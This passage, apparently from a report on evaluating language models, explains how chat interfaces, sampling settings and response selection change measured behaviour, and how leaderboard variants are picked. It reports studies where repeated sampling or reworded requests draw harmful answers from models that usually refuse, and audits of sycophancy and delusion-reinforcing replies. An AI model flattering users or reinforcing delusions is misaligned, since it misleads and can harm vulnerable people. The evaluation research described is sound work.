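If a tester could copy the interface's settings into the API, the cheaper API tests would be enough. Wang and colleagues first tried to do this by adding system prompts. The companies hide their real prompts from users, so they used publicly circulated versions, which may be incomplete or out of date. They had these for five of the seven systems, which gave 45 combinations of system and benchmark.

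The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the interface. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the remaining difference from the interface's 94.8% was not significant. The prompts did not close the gap in accuracy. Its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The individual gaps that Wang and colleagues list for the 45 combinations give lower averages, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so the published averages presumably come from a different calculation.

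They did change individual scores a great deal, as these examples show (all scores in per cent):

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with approximate prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

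In the first row, the prompt reproduced the interface score almost exactly. In the second, it moved the score toward the interface score but overshot, and in the last two it moved the score further away. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a scene, and it is not clear why a system prompt would lower GPT 5.3 Instant's score there by 25 points. A tester who added such a prompt and assumed that the API now behaved like the product could get results further from the product's than before.

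Wang and colleagues also varied temperature and top-p, two sampling settings that control how often less probable tokens appear. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points. Changing how much the models reasoned had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, where GPT 5.4's scores on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points. These tests covered four models on HellaSwag and the bias questions, with three runs per setting. They are good evidence that sampling does not explain the gap on those benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the settings on WinoGrande or the sycophancy measure, where the gaps were largest.

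The most important limitation is that the chat app and the API may use different checkpoints, or saved versions of the model's weights. Companies generally do not reveal which checkpoint produced a response. If the checkpoints differ, some of the gap comes from the models rather than the product layers. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to fix the gap, since rewriting the system prompt will not help if the checkpoint is the cause, but less to a customer who only wants to know whether an API score predicts what the app will do.

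The ChatGPT accounts in the audit were on the Enterprise plan, so users of the free version may see a different gap.

### Audits that disagree about the direction

Not all audits find that the interface is worse. Kirgis and colleagues studied conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories. They started with 14 opening messages, including one from someone who had slept for two hours and felt that the building's lifts were responding to their thoughts. The model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-4o or GPT-5 replied, either in ChatGPT or through the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

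Two research assistants rated each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. The table gives the average total per turn, weighted by strength.

| | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4o, helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, helpful | 5.05 | 3.22 |

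GPT-4o was much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored slightly worse in ChatGPT, but the difference in harmful behaviour is small enough to be due to chance.

The simulated user replied to whatever GPT-4o or GPT-5 had written, so after the first turn the conversations on the two surfaces had different contexts. For GPT-4o, the early difference between the surfaces still shrank, and after about 15 turns the replies on both were about equally delusion-reinforcing and escalating. A test with only a few turns would have overstated the gap for long conversations, which worry researchers most.

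Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with August results on the same 14 openings, taken from the benchmark they had adapted. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. If they had tested the API in August and ChatGPT in October, they might have mistaken this change for an effect of the interface.

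Results on sycophancy are also mixed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports more sycophancy in the interface than through the API for three of four models, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding for six of their seven systems. But DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy was much lower in its interface (43.0%) than through its API (82.3%).

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorse pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more endorsement. GPT-4.1 scored over 20 points higher through the API than on the web (34.7 and 12.6), while Gemini 3 Pro scored over 20 points lower through the API (15.0) than on the web (35.7). Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same on both in November 2025. In another round, its API score was still about 75, but most of its web answers scored zero.

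The difference between a model's API score and its interface score depends on the model, the behaviour and the date, so a tester cannot convert the first into the second by subtracting a standard amount. The tester has to measure the difference for the product in question, at least on a sample of the prompts.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The settings that Wang and colleagues varied had small effects on single questions. In a task that takes many steps, how the software handles earlier steps can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness sends the model the game's current state and carries out the model's moves.

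*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, condensing a long history so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

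More reasoning did not make up for the difference between the harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retained reasoning and compaction. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

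The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down for later, and is the figure to use when comparing it with other models on the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%, which much of the coverage compared with Sol's 7.8%. According to The Next Web, Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the matching comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's context management, so it is more relevant to developers who plan to use both. The 62.7% is a better starting point for developers whose own software discards the model's reasoning after each request.

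## How sampling settings and repeated draws change the outputs seen

After a product assembles the context, its software turns the model's probabilities into a response. In the audit of seven chatbots, temperature and top-p had little effect on average accuracy. They affect rare outputs far more, and changing a setting can make such outputs a hundred times rarer or remove them altogether.

### Drawing a response one token at a time

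A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Temperature, written T, divides the logits before the conversion:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower T shifts probability toward the tokens that were already probable, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

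Suppose that only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 5. The worse token then has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(5/T)).

| Temperature | Probability of the worse token | Chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who draws 1,000 responses at T = 1 will almost certainly see the worse token, but at T = 0.5 the tester will usually miss it. At T = 0 the tester would never see it, no matter how many responses they drew, even though the logits are the same in all three rows.

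Top-p removes the least likely tokens instead of making them rarer. The software ranks tokens by probability and draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-token example at T = 1, the better token has a probability of 99.3%, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the worse one. In the tenant's case, where "14" has 90% and "30" has 10%, the model always gives the right deadline at a top-p of 0.9, but gives the wrong one in a tenth of responses at 0.95.

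Temperature and top-p interact. At T = 2, the more likely token in the example has a probability of only 92.4%. If the software applies temperature before top-p, as is common, a top-p of 0.95 then keeps both tokens. A log that records only one of the settings is therefore not enough to work out which outputs were possible.

Small probabilities also add up over a long response. If each of 500 steps offered a choice like the one in the example, about 97% of responses at T = 1 would contain at least one of the worse tokens, compared with about 2% at T = 0.5. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an unusual word near the start can change everything after it. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal may answer the request if sampling produces a different opening.

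### How many draws it takes to see a rare output

If an output has probability p on each draw, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. All of n independent draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n independent draws has probability p of producing a given output, the chance of seeing that output at least once is close to the expected number of appearances, n × p, when n × p is small. The approximation becomes inaccurate as n × p approaches 1. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it to a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gets a probability of about 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

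By the same formula, a tester needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of seeing an output with probability p. That is roughly 450 draws for the worse token at T = 1 and 66,000 at T = 0.5.

Even at T = 1, a test with a single draw would miss the worse token 99.3% of the time. A product that answered the same question a million times would produce that token about 6,700 times at T = 1 and about 45 times at T = 0.5. One good answer in testing can't distinguish between these rates or rule out a rate of zero.

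Drawing one response to each of many prompts gives a better estimate of the average, but it cannot distinguish a small chance of failure on every prompt from a few prompts that always fail. Repeating the prompts can tell these cases apart, but each repeat needs a new random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices), because a fixed seed can reproduce the same response.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

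Greedy decoding (T = 0) involves no random choice, yet users of commercial APIs often get different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding and to how servers group requests.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. The lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

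The order of additions changes with the size of the batch. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the arithmetic differently for large and small groups. When the lab computed one row of a matrix product alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, the two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669. The test makes rounding unusually visible because it adds very large positive and negative terms that mostly cancel out. A common explanation for the variation is that the many processors inside a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical every time.

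In a language model the differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equal logits is higher, and the responses diverge from that token on. The tenant's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the app at that moment.

Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, summarizes the post in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) and reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the runs matched once the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. An OpenAI forum thread, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports a larger overhead for one task, which went from 26 seconds to 42.

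Repeating a prompt at T = 0 is a poor substitute for sampling. Rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits is chosen, but it will not produce the worse token in the example above, whose logit is 5 lower. A tester who sees some variation at T = 0 might wrongly conclude that the repeats have covered what the model could produce at T = 1.

### Refusals that change from draw to draw

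*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse changes between draws of the same prompt. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

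| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. These percentages depend partly on the number of draws. If a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label on each draw, five draws will include at least one about 23% of the time, and twenty draws about 64% of the time. Two studies with different numbers of seeds could therefore report quite different instability for the same model.

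Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0 to inconsistent labelling by the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Claude as the judge, the overall figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27% to 32%.

Instability also varied with the type of request. A keyword search found 112 prompts about copyrighted material, and 89% of them were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Much of the instability may come from uncertainty over whether reproducing a text counts as harm, which is less alarming than a model occasionally giving out dangerous instructions.

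For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, and more at higher temperatures. This is reasonable advice for finding a model's usual decision, but it would not protect against rare failures. If a prompt gets 19 refusals and one harmful answer, the model's usual decision is still to refuse.

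In the tail-risk paper, Angell and colleagues looked for such failures directly. They compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses at T = 1 for each of 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no added tricks to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
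| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe when tested with greedy decoding, but after 10,000 draws Llama has failed on more of the requests.

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which is another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm even if the model had refused every time. The large differences between models suggest that judge errors are not the whole explanation, but human checks of the flagged responses would make the percentages much more convincing.

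### An error guarantee that depends on the temperature

Changing the sampling settings can also invalidate a guarantee about a model's answers. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The user first runs the model on questions with known answers and scores each right answer, giving higher scores to answers that are less likely under the model. The user then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

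The guarantee holds only if the new scores come from the same process as the old ones. Suppose a threshold set at T = 1 admits to the prediction set any answer with a probability of at least 10%. A right answer with a probability of 20%, against 80% for a wrong one, is included. If the product runs at T = 0.5, the same logits give the right answer a probability of only 5.9%, so it is excluded. The two answers rank in the same order at both temperatures, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

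*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured this effect on eight small models and four benchmarks. Its 12 configurations combined four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three levels of numerical precision, since companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, they did so 90.2% of the time when calibration and deployment both used T = 0.5 and the lowest precision. When calibration instead used one of the other 11 configurations, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst configuration gave 50.8%.

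These figures come from an unfavourable case. T = 0.5 is the lowest temperature in the study, so nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations used a higher one, which makes the sets too small. Across all four deployment temperatures, Doula and Mühlhäuser's MMLU-Pro figure for mismatched calibration averaged 84.2%. The effect also varied by task. At T = 0.5, the average was 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and within a few points of the target on a benchmark of phone commands.

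They conclude that temperature and precision can each cause the loss on their own. But their averages for a fixed deployment setting still include calibrations that differ in both, so the comparison does not fully separate the two effects. Temperature looks like the larger factor, because averaging over the three deployment precisions at T = 0.5 gave almost the same result as the lowest precision alone (64.8% and 63.9%).

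A developer who knows the deployment settings can calibrate with them. If the settings may change, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each configuration and using the most permissive threshold. This restored the target in nearly all of their tests, but it also made the sets larger. A set is of little use if it contains most of the possible answers.

### Estimating the probability of a rare response

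Ordinary sampling is too expensive for very small probabilities, since an output with a one-in-a-million chance takes about 3 million draws to find reliably. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by drawing from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correcting for the alteration. Their estimate for a prompt c is

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, p(xᵢ | c) is the probability of response xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ | c) is its probability under the altered copy, and h is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio works like an importance weight, applied to responses instead of contexts.

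Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws and the altered copy gives one once in ten. Of 500 responses from the copy, about 50 are harmful. If each is a thousand times less probable under the original, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful response.

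Angell and colleagues checked the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted draws with the results of 10,000 ordinary draws. Most agreed closely. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, including on questions that tested for flattery and invented facts. They left out prompts for which the 10,000 draws contained no harmful response, because they had nothing to compare the estimates with. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

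The method can fail if the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model produces. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but a typical run would miss that kind of failure and give an estimate that is too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could not apply it to ChatGPT through the API.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For one request, the rewording most likely to elicit a harmful response raised the estimated probability of one from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

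### Rare prompts at temperature 0

A model that always picks the most probable token can still fail rarely if only a few unusual inputs trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case with three very small models. They drew each input token independently at random and tried to estimate how often the model would output a particular next token.

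Researchers compared two ways to estimate how often random inputs lead a model to output a target token. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the token more likely, then reweights the results. Activation extrapolation can work without finding any input that produces the token. In its more successful version, the researchers ran the model on n random inputs and recorded its internal state just before it computed the logits. They split each state into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part to make n² artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that lead to the target token.

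Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type, and chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding a one-in-10-million output.

They scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily. Importance sampling had the lowest average error, followed by the recombination method. A simpler extrapolation did barely better than using one estimate for every target.

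All of these scores include a correction fitted to other targets whose true probabilities were known. A developer worried about a rare catastrophe would not have such targets. The recombination method also assumes that the two parts of the internal state are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The study covers only single-token outputs on artificial text, which is very different from a conversation about a deposit.

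Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation. A model could compute a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. It might likewise be possible to estimate the probability of a failure whose trigger no tester can find.

### Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

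A deployed product receives far more prompts than any test contains, so at least one of them is likely to have a higher chance of producing an unwanted behaviour than any test prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how much higher using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above it, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

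For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the single worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor at each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test exceeded 0.01%. This forecast is sensitive to the slope, and would be about 0.4% if the factor were 1.3.

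The same line gives the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets a single response. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), the at-least-once formula with a separate probability pᵢ for each prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

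Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test used repeated sampling and counted any response that contained a key term. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were larger and so easier to estimate.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their own estimates for the reworded requests. They used a test set of 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, almost every request in the 70% also had a version in the test set. Predicting the response to an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

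Both forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution (P = Q) and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may put a new model to new uses. The sampling settings must also match, because a probability measured at T = 1 does not carry over to a product that runs at T = 0.5 or uses top-p. The forecasts extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to the 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT's consumer plans received each day in June 2025 would take more than six.

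## How choosing among candidate responses changes what is shown and rated

The rule for selecting among candidate responses also affects what users see, so a tester who knows only the context, the sampling settings and the model's probabilities may fail to predict it. In best-of-n selection, a scoring program picks the best of n candidate responses. A product with a filter may instead sample another response whenever the filter rejects one. Users also make selections when they press a regenerate button or pick one of two answers shown side by side.

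The choice also limits what people can rate, since nobody can give a thumbs-down to a candidate that the product discarded.

### How far best-of-n can move the displayed responses

Suppose that 20% of a model's responses to some request flatter the user, and that the scoring program always ranks flattering responses above the rest. If the user is shown the top-ranked of four independent candidates, they see a response without flattery only when none of the four flatters them, which happens 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. The user therefore sees flattery 59% of the time instead of 20%.

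If a share u of the model's responses score lower than a given response, the best of n candidates scores lower than it only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. That response is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as common among displayed responses as among single draws. With four candidates, the highest-scoring responses become four times as common and the median response half as common. The lowest-scoring quarter of the model's responses makes up only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, of what users see.

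A standard measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ r(y) × log[r(y)/p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of response y on a single draw and r(y) is its probability after selection. For best-of-n this is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For four candidates, the limit is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, using natural logarithms. At that limit, a typical displayed response is about 1.9 times as common as it would be without selection.

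The formula is exact when every response has a different score and none is very probable. Otherwise the true divergence is smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples where it levels off as n grows. It also levels off in the flattery example, because the scorer there distinguishes only two kinds of response.

| Candidates | Upper limit (nats) | Divergence in the example (nats) | Flattering responses shown |
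|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 97% |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a bound for the divergence in the opposite direction, n − 1 − log n, which is 1.61 nats for four candidates. This bound is larger because the divergence averages over the model's own responses, including the low-scoring ones that selection nearly eliminates. The larger divergence applies to an analyst who tries to infer the model's behaviour from a log of displayed answers, since the log contains very few of those low-scoring responses.

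### Retrying and regenerating

A filter can hide a failure completely while barely changing the distribution of displayed responses. Suppose 2% of a model's responses to every request are bad, and a filter catches all of them and resamples until a response passes. The displayed failure rate is then zero, but the displayed distribution diverges from the model's own by only 0.02 nats, because 98% of the model's responses were already acceptable.

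If an update raised the model's failure rate to 20%, the failure rate among displayed answers would still be zero. The only sign would be a rise in the average number of draws per request, from 1.02 to 1.25. Logging rejected candidates would let a developer notice the change at once. A developer who logs only displayed answers would not learn of it until a customer used the same model without the filter.

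Retrying does not help with requests that the model gets wrong on every draw, so the product still needs a refusal or a fallback for those.

A regenerate button lets users filter out bad answers. Suppose a model gives bad answers 10% of the time, and everyone who gets one presses the button once. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 first answers are bad, and 10 of their replacements are bad too. The failure rate is 10% among first answers and among all 1,100 responses, but only 1% among final answers, so an analyst who samples only final answers would report a tenth of the model's failure rate.

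This kind of selection removes only the failures that users notice. The tenant whose app gives her the wrong deadline has no reason to ask again, so the error stays in the log. Users can also regenerate an answer that was right but unwelcome. If 20% of sampled answers are flattering, a user who keeps regenerating until one appears, up to a total of four answers, ends with a flattering answer 59% of the time, the same rate as with the biased scorer.

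### How Chatbot Arena turns choices into scores

On Chatbot Arena, a public site that later became LMArena and then Arena, visitors compare two models' answers side by side. In the original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), visitors typed any prompt they liked and could continue the conversation with both unnamed models before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". They learned the models' names only after voting. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the votes provide little evidence about long ones.

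The site chose pairs of models in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. For a pair with n votes, this reduction is proportional to 1/√n − 1/√(n + 1). If two pairs have equally variable votes, the site would choose one with 100 votes about 30 times as often as one with 1,000.

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one number ξ and assumes

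probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + exp(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Published scores use a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead to winning 52%.

Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs would not dominate. This works like an importance weight for pairs, but it doesn't make the prompts resemble those in any particular product, so the scores still reflect what Arena's visitors ask and like. Only differences between scores matter, so the leaderboard would not change if every model became worse by the same amount.

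A single score per model also fits some comparisons poorly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Voters apparently judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, but a developer who uses Arena scores to compare a new version with its predecessor may underestimate how often voters prefer the better one.

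Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes began to count in May and come from chats with longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in these chats also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier responses. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases.

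### Publishing the best of many private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of letting some companies choose which scores to publish. A company could test several variants of a model privately, see how each did, and publish only the best. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

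Selecting the highest-scoring variant raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. By chance, a variant's measured score is more than two standard errors above its true score about 2.3% of the time. With 27 independent variants, the chance that this happens to at least one is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

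For closely matched models, the standard error is roughly 347/√N points after N votes, or about 11 points at Arena's 1,000-vote minimum. The best of 27 identical variants would then gain about 22 points, enough to make an even contest look like a 53% win rate. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, 22 points would be worth about seven places.

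Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference in performance. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

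The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere reports about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot both hold under the same assumptions, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For variants of equal quality, the formula above gives about 14 points in that case, which is much closer to Arena's figure than to 50 or 100.

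If the variants really differ, choosing the best one also raises the true score. Arena considers this desirable because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best at other work, or even the one the company releases. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

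Similar variants have fewer independent chances to score well by luck on a fixed benchmark, because they all answer the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. On Arena, different voters judge the variants on different prompts, so the chance errors in their scores are closer to independent.

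Publishing every score would not remove the problem entirely, because any ranking of noisy scores tends to put models that scored well by chance near the top (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026, *SOTA or Luck?*). A company can also enter near-copies openly and benefit if one does well. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy that does well by chance gains nothing. In their simulations, this made the leaderboard more accurate even when companies sometimes ranked their models wrongly.

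### Unequal sampling and Arena's later rules

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena's reweighting is meant to keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but a company whose models appear more often still gets more precise scores and more of the visitors' prompts.

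Those prompts are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They saw limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show a gain with human voters. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores across models, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on similar prompts.

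Arena denied having a secret policy. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants if there was capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, which is consistent with an open policy that large companies use the most.

In September 2025, Arena began marking scores as preliminary for models that had been tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in. New votes reduce the bias because they play no part in the company's choice of what to release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding an equal number of new votes halves the bias.

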